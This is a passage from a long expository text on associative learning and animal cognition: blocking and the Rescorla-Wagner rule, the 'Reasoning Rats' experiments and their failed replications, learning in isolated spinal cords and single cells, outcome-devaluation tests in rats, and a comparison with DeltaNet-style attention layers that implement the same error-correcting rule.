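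They suggest an experiment that could help. A quail watches pecking bring one food and stepping bring another, equally tasty but different in colour. It then eats its fill of one of the foods before it gets the lever. If the lever merely triggers an urge, the meal shouldn't affect whether the quail pecks or steps. If the quail has learned what each action brings, it should avoid the action that brings the food it has just filled up on. Nobody had done this experiment when they wrote.

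That result would rule out only one kind of association, a link between the sight of the lever and the urge to peck. The quail might still have linked pecking with red food, so that losing its appetite for red food suppressed pecking through that link. Some associative models of goal-directed action in psychology work in roughly this way.

Papineau and Heyes conclude that "rational" and "associative" are not clear alternatives. A quail that has linked pecking with red food has the information that pecking brings red food. Together with hunger, this information makes it peck, much as the premises of practical reasoning lead to a decision. Associative learners can draw only a few of the inferences that an ideal reasoner could. A quail that has only linked the sight of pecking with the sight of eating also has information about pecking and food, but it can't use it to decide what to do. But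 no real animal can draw every inference from what it knows, so calling an animal rational in that sense wouldn't explain anything. Papineau and Heyes would instead ask which inferences an animal can draw, and what mechanism lets it do so.

An action that met both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria would show that the animal uses information about what the action causes and about what the animal currently wants. But the animal might still store that information in associations.

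### Blocking as an inference

Blocking has become a test case because both sides have a detailed explanation of it. According to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the learner fails to learn about the added cue. Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond hold that people learn perfectly well that the cue and the outcome went together, and then reason that the cue made no difference. In the example of the patient who reacts to apples, and later to apples with beans, the reasoning would go like this:

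1. If apples and beans both cause a reaction, eating them together should cause a stronger reaction than eating apples alone.
2. The reaction to both was no stronger.
3. So they aren't both causes.
4. Apples are a cause, because the patient reacted to apples alone.
5. So beans are not.

Two things can undermine this argument. People who have learned that the effects of different allergy causes don't add together have no reason to accept its first step. And if the reaction to apples was already as severe as a reaction can be, nobody can tell whether the beans contributed anything.

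Patricia Cheng's theory of causal judgement makes a related point with a formula, here for a cue X that comes together with a known cause A:

power of X = (P(outcome with A and X) − P(outcome with A alone)) / (1 − P(outcome with A alone))

P stands for probability. If A causes a reaction half the time and adding X leaves the rate at half, the power of X is 0 divided by 0.5, which is 0. If A always causes a reaction, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so the learner should remain undecided. The formula accounts for how often an outcome occurs but not how strong it is. Taken literally, it leaves the power of Kamin's light undefined, because shock had followed the noise every time.

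In *Reasoning Rats* (2006), Beckers, Miller and colleagues reviewed evidence that people behave as the inferential account predicts. People show little blocking after learning that two allergenic foods together cause no worse a reaction than either alone, and blocking is much easier to obtain when the reaction is below its maximum. A demanding second task leaves simpler learning intact but weakens blocking, which shouldn't happen if blocking is automatic.

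### "Reasoning Rats"

Beckers and colleagues then tried the same manipulations on rats. Each of their three experiments used 72 thirsty rats, in groups of 12, that had learned to press a lever for water. With the lever removed, rats in the blocking groups first heard a tone, A, that ended in shock. They then heard A together with a series of clicks, X, which also ended in shock. The control rats had the same training, except that the first phase used a different tone, B, instead of A. Finally, the experimenters put the lever back and measured how much the clicks alone suppressed pressing.

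The experiments differed in what happened before the blocking procedure. In the first, some rats received two other cues, C and D. Each cue ended in a 0.7-milliamp shock, and so did the two together, which gave these rats evidence that combining causes of shock doesn't make the shock stronger. Other rats had the same number of equally strong shocks but no such evidence, either because a third cue, E, replaced the combination or because they never received C and D together. The experimenters then gave 12 trials with A alone, which normally produces strong blocking in their laboratory.

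In the second experiment, C and D together ended in a stronger shock than either alone, so causes did add up. The experimenters gave only four trials with A alone, to see whether the pretraining would strengthen a weak effect. In the third experiment, the rats first received shocks of two strengths, without any cues, in a box that smelled of mint. The experimenters later used one of the two strengths for the blocking procedure.

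The last column of the table gives the difference between the blocked and control rats, divided by the typical spread within a group. Psychologists usually regard 0.8 as large.

| Experiment | Experience before the blocking procedure | Size of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D, and both together: same shock | −0.07 |
| 1 | C, D and E separately: same shock | 1.53 |
| 1 | C alone, and D with E: same shock | 2.48 |
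| 2 | C, D, and a stronger shock for both together | 0.83 |
| 2 | C, D, and a stronger shock for E | 0.10 |
| 2 | C alone, and a stronger shock for D with E | 0.93 |
| 3 | Shocks of 0.4 and 0.75 mA, then blocking with 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Shocks of 0.75 and 1.0 mA, then blocking with 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 3 | Shocks of 0.4 and 0.75 mA, then blocking with 0.4 | 1.38 |

The first and third experiments came out as the inferential account predicts. Rats that had learned that the effects of causes don't add together showed no blocking. In the third experiment, two groups of rats went through the blocking procedure with the same shock, but only those that had already felt a stronger one showed blocking. For the others, the shock was the worst they had felt, so they could not tell whether the clicks would have made it worse. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not obviously explain this result. If λ depended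 on a shock's strength relative to others the rat had felt, the rats trained with their strongest shock should have shown more blocking than the rest, because a larger λ widens the gap between blocked and control learners.

In the second experiment, pretraining in which causes added up didn't reliably increase blocking. Beckers and colleagues suggest that rats may assume from the start that causes add up, so they learned nothing new from the pretraining. That may be right, but the researchers changed the premises they attributed to the rats after seeing the result, and this kind of adjustment is what makes propositional theories hard to refute.

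The first experiment is also in tension with the third. All the shocks in the first were equally strong, so those rats had never felt a stronger one. If the explanation of the third experiment is right, they should have been unable to judge whether the clicks added anything, yet two of the groups showed the strongest blocking of all. Beckers and colleagues accept that blocking can occur where the inference isn't available, and think that associations probably contribute as well. So even on their account, blocking is not itself a sign of reasoning, and the evidence for reasoning is in which conditions make blocking appear or disappear.

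### Associative replies

Livesey and Boakes had suggested that people who learn that causes don't add up start to treat each combination as a new cue. What they know about A would then have little bearing on A with X, so there would be no blocking. Beckers and colleagues doubt that this explains their results with rats. If the rats had treated A with X as a new cue, the control rats that had this pretraining should have reacted less to X alone than other control rats, but they didn't.

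The psychologist Mark Haselgrove replied in 2010 that cues may share elements, and that under the Rescorla-Wagner rule the effect of pretraining can then transfer from one set of cues to another. In a simplified example, each cue has one element of its own and one common to all the cues, such as the sudden change when anything comes on. The common element counts once, however many cues are present. Let λ be 1, let all elements learn at the same rate, and let each phase of training last until the error is zero.

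If C, D and the two together are all followed by the same shock, the common part must end with a strength of 1 and the separate parts with 0, because no other values make all three totals equal 1. When A, B, or A with X is later paired with shock, the common part already predicts it, so nothing more is learned and X on its own has a strength of 1 in both groups. The other kinds of pretraining leave less strength in the common part, so more is left to be divided among the later cues.

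| Pretraining | Common part afterwards | X in blocked learner | X in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, and both together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, D and E separately | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.083 |
| C alone, and D with E | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.933 | 0.133 |

The differences fall in the same order as the three results of the rats' first experiment. The example shows that learning about C and D can abolish blocking of X in a system that has no notion of causes adding up. It doesn't show that this happened in the rats, because it assumes much longer training than they had and gives only small differences. It also doesn't explain the third experiment, in which no cues appeared during pretraining.

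A better test would give the evidence about C and D after the blocking procedure. Beckers and colleagues report that in people this weakens blocking much as pretraining does, which makes sense if people reconsider what they have already learned. In the shared-element learner, by contrast, the effect depends little on whether the evidence shows that causes don't add up. Without extra training, X ends up 0.33 weaker in the blocked learner than in the control. Later trials with C, D and both together reduce the difference to 0.17, but trials with C, D and E separately still reduce it to 0.21. If evidence that causes don't add up abolished blocking in rats when given after the blocking procedure, the result would be much harder to explain without inference.

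Kamin's rats received a different kind of new evidence when the noise came without shock after the joint trials. A rat that reasoned about causes might then have begun to suspect that the light caused the shock, but the blocking persisted. Some later experimenters have also found that it persists, and others that it does not. In any case, a rat that reasoned could equally well have concluded that the shocks had stopped altogether.

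Barberia and colleagues reply more generally that an animal that adapts to a world with rules will behave as if it knew the rules. Pavlov's dog salivates only when the metronome ticks, which fits the rule "if metronome, then food", but the rule describes what the dog does without explaining how it does it. They find propositional accounts useful for describing behaviour and suggesting new experiments, and they show that a simple associative network can reproduce some of the inferences people draw about chains of causes. Their argument means that the inferential account won't be a full rival to the associative one until someone specifies how a rat carries out the inference, though it doesn't prove that Beckers's rats learned by association.

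### Fifteen failures to obtain blocking

To study what makes blocking appear or disappear, researchers need a procedure that reliably produces it. Beckers and De Houwer, two of the researchers behind the rat experiments, looked for one with colleagues. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports the 15 experiments they ran with mice and rats in Leuven and Los Angeles. Some used shock and some used food, and all closely followed published procedures. None produced a statistically significant blocking effect.

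For the last attempt, they repeated a published experiment by Taylor and colleagues as closely as they could, with 60 rats, and registered the plan in advance. The rats heard a sound that signalled food on 150 trials, then had 50 trials with a sound and a light together. In the test, neither group reacted much to the light, though further training showed that the rats could learn about it. The sound had apparently overshadowed the light in both groups, so blocking could not be detected.

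Taken together, the results of the 15 experiments were nearly eight times as probable if there was no blocking effect as if there was one. But when Maes and colleagues added 11 earlier results from their own circle, including those of "Reasoning Rats", the combined evidence favoured blocking by more than 100 to 1. They conclude that blocking is real but depends on conditions that nobody has properly identified, and that journals have probably published too many successes and too few failures.

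They also point out that a number of published reports used control groups that can't establish true blocking, although they don't doubt that many reports of the effect are genuine. Kamin's control rats had no first phase, so his blocked rats had felt 16 more shocks before they first saw the light and may have become used to shock. The reversed-order group doesn't rule this out, since those rats had their extra shocks afterwards. Kamin's other data partly address the problem, because the rats that heard the noise without shock before the joint trials had also felt the earlier shocks, and they learned about the light normally.

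Soto argued in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that most of the failures were to be expected. In 10 of the 15 experiments, A and X were cues to the same sense, such as two sounds. Several recent models imply that animals tend to treat similar cues presented together as a single whole, so less of what they know about A applies to the combination and blocking is weaker. In three more experiments, the control animals hardly reacted to X, so the blocked animals could not react noticeably less. This leaves two failures, both in mice.

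Maes and colleagues answered that other experimenters have often obtained blocking with cues from the same sense. "Reasoning Rats" itself used tones and clicks. The models predict no blocking at all only if animals treat the two cues as completely fused, and the models do not predict when that will happen. Maes and colleagues also estimated that each of the 10 experiments had at least a 70 per cent chance of detecting blocking. The probability that all 10 would miss it is then at most 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million.

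The 70 per cent comes from the size of the effect in published experiments. If journals mostly print successes, the published effects are too large and the true chance of detection was lower. Their main criticism of Soto still stands, because a model that can accommodate both blocking and its absence, depending on a setting that nobody knows beforehand, didn't predict these failures.

### Blocking as a marker

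A failure to find blocking is weak evidence for classifying a learning system, because the same system might show blocking under a different procedure. At Binghamton University, in the laboratory where the "Reasoning Rats" experiments took place, 12 trials with the first cue produced robust blocking, eight produced a weak effect and four produced almost none. Overshadowing also depends on the procedure. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list experiments in which it weakened when the training or the cues lasted longer, when trials came close together, or when the cues predicted the outcome less reliably.

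The failures to find blocking also do not refute the idea that prediction errors drive learning. Soto points out that the case for this idea never depended on blocking alone. The idea also explains overshadowing, and the weakening of two well-trained cues when they are presented together with a single outcome.

If the control group rules out other causes, such as getting used to the shock, a positive result shows that one cue has reduced the response to another, but not how. The learner may have failed to associate the second cue with the outcome, as Rescorla and Wagner thought, or may have concluded that the second cue was irrelevant. On a third view, Miller and Matzel's comparator hypothesis, the animal does associate the second cue with the outcome, but its response at the test depends on how that association compares with others, including the one between the first cue and the outcome.

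To separate inference from other explanations of blocking, an experimenter would have to keep the learner's experience of X the same and change only what it knows about other cues. Ideally, this would happen after the blocking procedure, with cues that share as little as possible with X.

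## Which simple systems show blocking, overshadowing or conditioning

It is hard to settle whether Beckers's rats reasoned, because nobody can directly observe what a rat computes between hearing a tone and pressing a lever. With some artificial systems, though, we know every step because their makers wrote it down. In one kind of artificial memory, the step that stores new information is the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

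### A memory layer that runs the rule

Language models use attention layers to carry information from earlier parts of a text to later parts. One family of these layers, linear attention, stores that information in a grid of numbers. At each step the layer receives a "value", which is the pattern to store, and a "key", which is the pattern used to retrieve it. When the layer later receives a similar key, it multiplies that key by the grid and gets back something close to the stored value.

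The simplest version just adds each new pairing to the grid:

new memory = old memory + key × value

A version called DeltaNet first works out what the memory already returns for the key, and stores only the difference:

new memory = old memory + k × key × (value − what the memory returns for the key)

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) points out that the second line is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The key corresponds to the cue, the value to the outcome, the grid to the associative strengths and k to the learning rate. The proof is a substitution of one set of symbols for the other. The match applies only to the memory the layer builds while reading one sequence, not to the slow training that sets the network's other parameters.

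Because the rule is the same, anything that follows from it by algebra is true of the layer too. Qiao measures blocking with an index:

blocking index = 1 − (response to B in the blocked learner / response to B in the control)

The index is 0 if earlier training with A makes no difference to B, and 1 if it stops B from gaining anything. For the error-correcting rule, Qiao proves that it depends on only two things, the learning rate and the number of earlier trials with A, here written n:

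blocking index = 1 − (1 − k)^n

The formula is easy to derive:

1. Each trial with A closes a fraction k of the gap between prediction and outcome, so after n trials the remaining gap is (1 − k)^n.
2. When A and B first appear together, the control starts with a gap of 1 and the blocked learner with a gap of (1 − k)^n.
3. From then on both learners go through the same arithmetic, so B always gains (1 − k)^n times as much in the blocked learner as in the control.

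With a learning rate of 0.5 and four earlier trials, the index is 1 − 0.0625, or 0.9375. This agrees with the worked example at the start, where B gained one-sixteenth as much as in the control. The index doesn't depend on the number of joint trials, which fits Kamin's finding that extra joint trials didn't weaken the block. With a rate of 0.3, the index is 0.76 after four earlier trials and 0.997 after sixteen. Kamin's rats also showed a partial block after four and a nearly complete one after sixteen.

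The index is exactly 0 for the version that only adds, because B gains the same amount on every joint trial, regardless of what the memory already holds about A.

Qiao also ran the rules on simulated cues. At five learning rates, the index matched the formula to within one ten-millionth. Qiao notes that this confirms only the algebra. The formula assumes that the patterns for A and B don't overlap, and that the pattern for the two together is their sum. When Qiao rescaled the combined pattern to the size of a single cue, the index fell from 0.942 to 0.672. So even in a system that runs the rule exactly, the strength of blocking depends on how the system represents two cues at once, as Soto suspected it does in rats.

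### What survives in trained networks

The other parts of a whole network might mask or cancel the memory's effect. To test this, Qiao trained small networks of one or two layers to recall random cue-outcome pairs, 4 to 16 at a time. The training never included a blocking procedure. Qiao then ran a blocking procedure on the trained networks and compared their response to B with that of a control.

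| How the memory stores pairs | Index by direction of output | Index by summation test |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting (DeltaNet) | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| Adding only | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Adding, with gradual forgetting | −0.001 | 0.040 |

Blocking survived but fell from 0.942 to 0.084, partly because of how it was measured. The first index compares only the direction of the network's output with the direction of the outcome, so a weak response in the right direction scores as high as a strong one. Qiao therefore added a summation test, which presents B together with another cue, G, that predicts a different outcome. If B is blocked, the network should respond mostly with G's outcome, and if it isn't, with a mixture of the two outcomes. Both tests show more blocking in the same networks, but they differ on how much, and the adding networks no longer score exactly zero in the summation test.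 With two layers, the difference between the networks remained in the summation test, but one run out of three produced most of the average on the first index.

These were small networks on artificial tasks, and the result doesn't carry over to attention in general. Standard (softmax) attention has no exact counterpart among the learning rules and scored 0.014 on the summation test. Yet it did better than every other kind on Qiao's recall tasks, so a system can keep track of which outcome follows each cue very well without showing blocking. In one of these tasks, each cue switched to a new outcome halfway through, and softmax attention scored 1.000 against 0.964 for DeltaNet.

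Qiao reports overshadowing in all the versions that store a grid, with or without an error term. When one cue was three times as intense as the other, the network responded about three times as strongly to it (3.12 times with error correction, 3.04 times with adding only). But a test of overshadowing also requires training the weaker cue alone, which this comparison leaves out. Under the plain adding rule, four trials with intensities of 3 and 1 give strengths of 12 and 4, and the weaker cue would also have reached 4 if trained alone. Under the error-correcting rule, the weaker cue gains less strength than it would alone, because the stronger cue reduces the error. So only the error-correcting rule produces overshadowing as psychologists define it for animals.

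A system that uses the same rule as a theory of animal learning also shares the theory's failures. When a cue repeatedly appears without its outcome, an animal's response to it fades, but often returns after a delay. Qiao proves that the response can't return in an error-correcting memory if the items that come during the delay are unrelated to the cue. Across 60 trained networks of various kinds, the largest average recovery in any setting was 0.29 per cent of the original response.

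Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria could not be applied to these networks as Qiao set them up, because the order of cues and outcomes was fixed and a network's output did not change its next input.

In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) report blocking and overshadowing, among other effects, in a rather different design. They modelled a network of brain cells, each with two compartments. One compartment receives the outcome, the other receives the cue, and the cell adjusts its connections until the cue alone makes it fire as the outcome would. The network learned 16 cue-outcome pairs in about 32 presentations each. The model also computes an expectation, E, for each known outcome, and sets a surprise signal to 1 − E when the outcome arrives. The larger the surprise, the faster the cells learn, so if one cue has already brought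 E close to 1, they learn almost nothing about a second cue. This signal is close to what Kamin meant by surprise, but it is a subtraction, and the model doesn't act on its surroundings.

### Conditioning below the cut

Living tissue can show similar effects with very little of the nervous system involved. In the spinal cord experiments that Siegel and Allan were referring to, surgeons cut a rat's spinal cord high in the back, at the second thoracic vertebra. The rat can still use its forelimbs, but no signals pass between its brain and its hind legs or tail, so any learning about stimuli to those parts must happen below the cut.

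Grau, Salinas and colleagues (1990), in *Associative Learning and Memory for an Antinociceptive Response in the Spinalized Rat*, tested whether a rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, could learn a Pavlovian relation. Grau and Joynes (2005) describe the procedure in *A Neural-Functionalist Approach to Learning*. The cues were mild ten-second shocks to the left or right hind leg, and for each rat only one leg's cue ended with a strong shock to the tail. Each rat received each cue 30 times over an hour. A strong shock temporarily makes a rat less sensitive to pain. To test whether the cue now had the same effect, the experimenters waited an hour, then shone a hot light on the tail during each cue and timed how long the rat took to flick its tail away. The rats were slower during the cue that had come before the tail shock, and the difference faded as testing continued without further tail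 shocks.

Other laboratories had found something similar with a leg reflex. When weak stimulation of one nerve regularly preceded strong stimulation of another, the weak stimulation came to bend the leg more strongly. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, report that the animals learned this only if the weak stimulation came first.

In 1994 Illich, Salinas and Grau added reports of blocking and overshadowing. In the overshadowing procedure, a leg cue presented with a more noticeable one gained less control over the tail flick. They also found latent inhibition, in which presenting a cue by itself before training slows later learning about it. With these results, the evidence that a spinal cord shows the characteristic effects of Pavlovian learning is as good as the evidence for many whole animals.

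### Is it association?

Grau and Joynes came to doubt that the spinal cord was forming any associations. They described three ways that pairing a cue with a strong shock could change the response to the cue.

| Mechanism | Does the cue produce the response before training? | Paired cue compared with unpaired cue | Paired cue compared with a new cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from habituation | yes | stronger | no stronger |
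| Pairing-specific sensitisation | yes | stronger | stronger |
| Association | ideally not | stronger | stronger |

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated event. A person who moves into a flat above a bakery soon stops waking when the shutters go up. If a fire alarm followed the shutters every morning, they would probably go on waking at the shutters. This is protection from habituation, because they would have kept their original response to the noise rather than acquired a new one. In sensitisation, the alarm would make the noise more disturbing than it was on the first day.

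In 1996, Joynes and Grau tested whether this scheme fits the spinal rats. The leg cues reduced sensitivity to pain even before training. A cue presented 30 times alone did this less than a new cue, while a cue paired with tail shock kept its original effect. This fits protection from habituation, but the paired cue might instead have lost its original effect and gained a new one by association. To distinguish these possibilities, they changed the training in ways that usually strengthen association. With five times as many trials, the paired cue also lost its effect, and the difference between the cues disappeared. The difference also disappeared when they made the time between trials five times as long, because the rats then habituated little to either cue.

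In some experiments with intact animals, conditioned responses also weaken after very long training, so the first of these results isn't conclusive by itself. But in those experiments the strong shock had become less effective, and an overtrained cue affected the animals much as a new cue did. In the spinal rats, the new cue had a greater effect than either trained cue. This difference and the result for longer intervals make protection from habituation the better explanation.

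The argument that followed was mostly about whether to call this effect conditioning. Grau and Joynes wanted to count protection from habituation as one of several mechanisms of Pavlovian conditioning, since the order and timing of two stimuli change the response in a lasting way. Reilly and Schachtman (2005), in *Pavlovian Conditioning Requires Ruling Out Nonassociative Factors to Claim Conditioning Occurred*, replied that researchers normally treat such effects as artefacts to be ruled out. In their view, a conditioned response reflects an association through which the cue makes the animal expect the outcome. They also asked whether the spinal effects were specific to the trained stimulus, and whether the cue presented without shock had come to suppress the response, which would exaggerate the difference between responses to the two cues.

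Grau and Joynes reply that a strict rule would disqualify a good deal of respectable research. A rule that excludes every cue with some effect of its own would exclude much of fear conditioning, because the lights and tones in those experiments usually make rats freeze a little before any shock is given. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the spinal findings as unimportant. But the two sides disagree less about belief than they seem to, because neither thinks these spinal rats had learned to expect the tail shock.

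If the spinal cord's learning is protection from habituation, a system may show blocking and overshadowing without forming the kind of association that psychologists usually infer from those effects. But the tests of mechanism used simple pairings, not the blocking procedure, so blocking in the cord could have some other basis. Grau and Joynes suggest that any system that can learn a relation between a cue and an outcome may show competition between cues. Qiao's adding memory is a counterexample, because it stores which outcome went with which cue but has a blocking index of zero.

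### A leg that learns to stay up

The spinal cord can also learn from consequences, as it does in leg-position learning. *The Lower Bounds of Cognition*, a 2009 chapter by the philosopher Colin Allen with Grau and Mary Meagher, discusses what we can learn from spinal cords about where cognition begins. If it begins with learning from the effects of one's own behaviour, a piece of spinal cord may count as cognitive.

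*Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes an apparatus in which a rat with a cut spinal cord rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. A wire taped to one paw touches salt water when the leg hangs down, completing a circuit that shocks a muscle in that leg. The shock makes the leg bend, which lifts the wire out of the water and stops the shock.

*Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* describes how experimenters run the rats in sets of three. The "master" rat gets a shock whenever its leg is down. The "yoked" rat gets a shock whenever the master does, wherever its own leg is. The third rat gets no shocks. Over half an hour, master rats hold the leg up for longer and longer and so receive less shock. Yoked rats' legs twitch at each shock but don't stay up.

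The master and yoked rats get the same shocks at the same times, so the number of shocks can't explain the difference. But a shock that always arrives when the leg is down might affect the muscle differently from one that arrives at random. The experimenters therefore tested all three groups again with shocks that depended on leg position. The masters learned faster than the rats that had never been shocked, and the yoked rats failed to learn. Grau and colleagues report that six minutes of shock unrelated to leg position prevented this learning a day later, even when the earlier shocks had gone to the other leg or the tail.

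This is better evidence of agency than blocking, because what the leg did determined what happened next and the cord's behaviour changed accordingly. On Dretske's view, that is most of what agency requires, though Butlin would ask whether the cord can also learn to do one thing for the sake of a later one. The evidence still falls far short of showing that the cord believes raising the leg prevents shock. Grau and colleagues explain the learning by signals from the leg about its own position. Shock always begins with the leg in the same position for the master rat, but not for the yoked rat. A cord that registers this regularity doesn't need to separately record an action, a consequence and the link between them. The learning also turned out to be driven by the start of the shock rather than its end, which counts against the idea that the leg stays up because relief rewarded lifting it.

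After rats had trained for 30 minutes, they no longer needed the spinal cord to keep the leg up, so a representation of shock in the cord was not what kept it there. The rats held the position just as long after experimenters numbed the cord with a local anaesthetic, cut the nerve to the muscle, or removed the section of cord that the learning had depended on. Numbing the cord or cutting the nerve before training would have prevented learning. But the leg soon dropped when the experimenters applied curare, which blocks the chemical signal from nerve endings to muscle. Grau and colleagues conclude that training had strengthened the connection between nerve and muscle.

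None of these experiments tested for a desire by changing how bad the shock was after training. Rats that learned to control the shock and then received uncontrollable shocks could still learn new things afterwards, but the experimenters did not measure whether the old response faded once it no longer controlled the shock, which a test of belief would require.

### Single cells

Conditioning has been claimed even in single cells. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into dishes of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, with food bacteria on the wire in some of the trials. When she later lowered a clean wire, more cells gathered on it in these dishes than in dishes where the wire had never carried food. Critics objected that bacteria left in the water could have drawn the cells to that spot without any learning about the wire. In *Reconsidering the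 evidence for learning in single cells* (2021), Samuel Gershman and colleagues argued that her findings deserve another look, but the objection is still serious. Gelber did this work before Kamin described blocking. Gathering at the wire could also be a reaction to the wire as much as a means of getting food.

Gershman's group has since studied *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that contracts when jolted. In a 2026 preprint, they paired weak taps with strong ones. *Stentor* is well known for habituating, or contracting less as the same tap is repeated. Habituation involves only one stimulus, whereas conditioning would require the strong tap to change the response to the weak one because of its timing. Grau and Joynes's scheme also applies here. If a weak tap makes the cell contract before any training, a stronger response to a paired tap than to an unpaired one could be protection from habituation.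 To show more than that, an experimenter would have to find that the paired tap also produces a stronger response than a tap that is new to the cell, and then distinguish association from sensitisation. Neither result would test for belief or desire, because contracting doesn't prevent the strong tap.

### What a positive result is worth

| System | Blocking | Overshadowing | Learning from consequences | Test of belief or desire |
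|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory layer | yes, by algebra; weak in trained networks | follows from the rule | no actions to learn about | none |
| Adding memory layer | no, by algebra | no, compared with a cue trained alone | no actions to learn about | none |
| Vafidis and Rangel's network | reported | reported | no actions to learn about | none |
| Isolated spinal cord | reported | reported | yes, leg position | none |
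| *Paramecium* in Gelber's experiments | not tested | not tested | not tested | none |

A system that only adds up pairings can't produce blocking. An experimenter who finds blocking, with suitable controls, can therefore conclude that what the system already predicts affects what it learns or how it responds. This helps researchers work out what kind of memory a network or nerve circuit contains.

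How strongly blocking supports belief depends on the alternative explanation. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to have a belief about the outcome or merely to run the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and that a believer would show blocking 80% of the time and the rule every time. Seeing blocking then slightly lowers the odds on belief, from 1 to 1 to 0.8 to 1. If the alternative were a system that adds up pairings and appears to show blocking 5% of the time through experimental error, the same observation would favour belief by 16 to 1. Kamin's result seemed to reveal so much about the rat's mind partly because his contemporaries were mostly considering alternatives of that kind. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has been one of the alternatives only since 1972.

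## Tests of belief and desire in rats

Blocking can't show whether an animal has a belief about an outcome or is only following the Rescorla-Wagner rule. But when a rat presses a lever for food, experimenters can test whether the pressing depends on both the belief and the desire that Heyes and Dickinson require.

An older explanation of lever pressing requires neither belief nor desire. At the end of the nineteenth century, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" that opened when the cat took an action such as pressing a lever or pulling a string. At first a cat clawed and bit at everything, but over many trials it dropped the movements that didn't get it out. Blaisdell (2008) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* that Thorndike concluded the cats did not understand what their movements did. He thought success only strengthened a link between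 the sight of the box and the movement, and that the cat stored nothing about the result. Psychologists call such a response a habit.

A habit and a goal-directed action can look the same. Someone who flicks the switch on entering a dark room may want light, or may just be doing what they always do there. If they know the power is out and flick the switch anyway, they are acting from habit.

In an experiment from the psychologist Edward Tolman's laboratory, rats ran through a maze to a dish of bran mash for nine trials. On the tenth they found a sunflower seed, which they liked less, and on the eleventh they ran more slowly. They seemed to have been expecting mash, though a poor reward might also weaken a habit directly, even in a rat that expected nothing. A better test would change how much the rat values the outcome without letting the rat earn the changed outcome by acting.

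### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments of this kind. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the procedure:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, either sugar pellets or grain pellets. They also received the other kind free.
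2. The experimenters took the lever away. They made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, and repeated this until the rats refused it. The experimental group came to dislike the food they had earned, and the control group came to dislike the free food.
3. The lever came back, but pressing it now brought nothing. The experimenters counted the presses.

In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. In later tests, where pressing brought food again, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

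Each part of the design removes a simpler explanation.

| Part of the design | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Both groups became ill after eating | Illness or a general loss of appetite made the rats press less |
| The lever was absent when the rats became ill | The rats connected pressing itself with illness |
| No food came during the test | Earning a nasty pellet punished the rats for pressing |
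| The later tests compared the aversions | One group simply disliked its food more |

The rats learned that pressing the lever brought a certain food while they still liked that food. They learned to dislike the food when there was no lever to press, so they had never pressed and received a food they disliked. To press less in the test, they had to combine the two things they had learned. Thorndike's habit can't explain this, because it includes no information about the food, so the new dislike could not affect it.

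Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, take this kind of result to illustrate "agency and intentionality". That conclusion is slightly premature. The rats that disliked the earned pellets still pressed sometimes, and the researchers suspected that these remaining presses were habit, so the same rat may have pressed partly out of habit and partly to get pellets. A dislike of pellets could also reduce pressing in another way. The lever was more closely associated with the earned food than with the free food. If the sight of the lever had come to attract the rats, as a lit disc attracts pigeons, then making them dislike the pellets might have made the lever less attractive too. The rats would then have approached the lever less, and so pressed it less, without knowing what pressing did.

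### Two actions and two directions

An experimenter can learn more by giving each rat more than one action to choose from. In Colwill and Rescorla's 1985 experiment, which Blaisdell describes, rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain. For each rat, one action always brought sugar solution and the other always brought food pellets. The experimenters then paired one of these foods with a mild toxin. In the test, the rats cut down on the action that had earned that food, but not on the other. Since each rat did both actions, sluggishness or fear of the box can't explain the difference.

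Balleine and Dickinson obtained the same pattern in 1998 with a large meal instead of poison. Their rats pressed one lever for a salty version of a carbohydrate drink and another for a lemon-flavoured version. After an hour of free access to one flavour, they pressed less on the lever that had earned it. What the rats had learned about each lever therefore included the flavour of its drink.

Recent experiments pair one food with illness while keeping the rat's experience with the two foods otherwise equal. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), each rat had 15 minutes with one food on one day, followed by an injection that caused nausea. On another day it had 15 minutes with the other food, followed by a harmless injection. After five such rounds, each rat had been given both foods equally often and had received the same number of injections after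 each.

But a lever and a chain are different objects in different places, so rats may become attracted to each one separately. The bidirectional control avoids this by using one object that moves two ways. In *Bidirectional Instrumental Conditioning* (1996), Dickinson, Campos and colleagues trained hungry rats to push a vertical pole in one direction for one food and in the opposite direction for another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it.

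The pole had come before both foods, so if it had lost some of its attraction, the rats should have pushed it less in both directions. A critic could still explain the result by attraction, but only by assuming that the two sides of the pole had separate attractions and that a rat standing on one side tends to push a particular way. That is possible but much less natural than saying that the rats had learned which movement brought which food. An instrumental belief requires this kind of information, and the chicks in Hershberger's runway showed no sign of having it.

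### Contingency degradation

Devaluation changes what the outcome is worth. To test the belief more directly, an experimenter changes whether the action makes any difference. Psychologists often measure this difference as:

ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome without the action)

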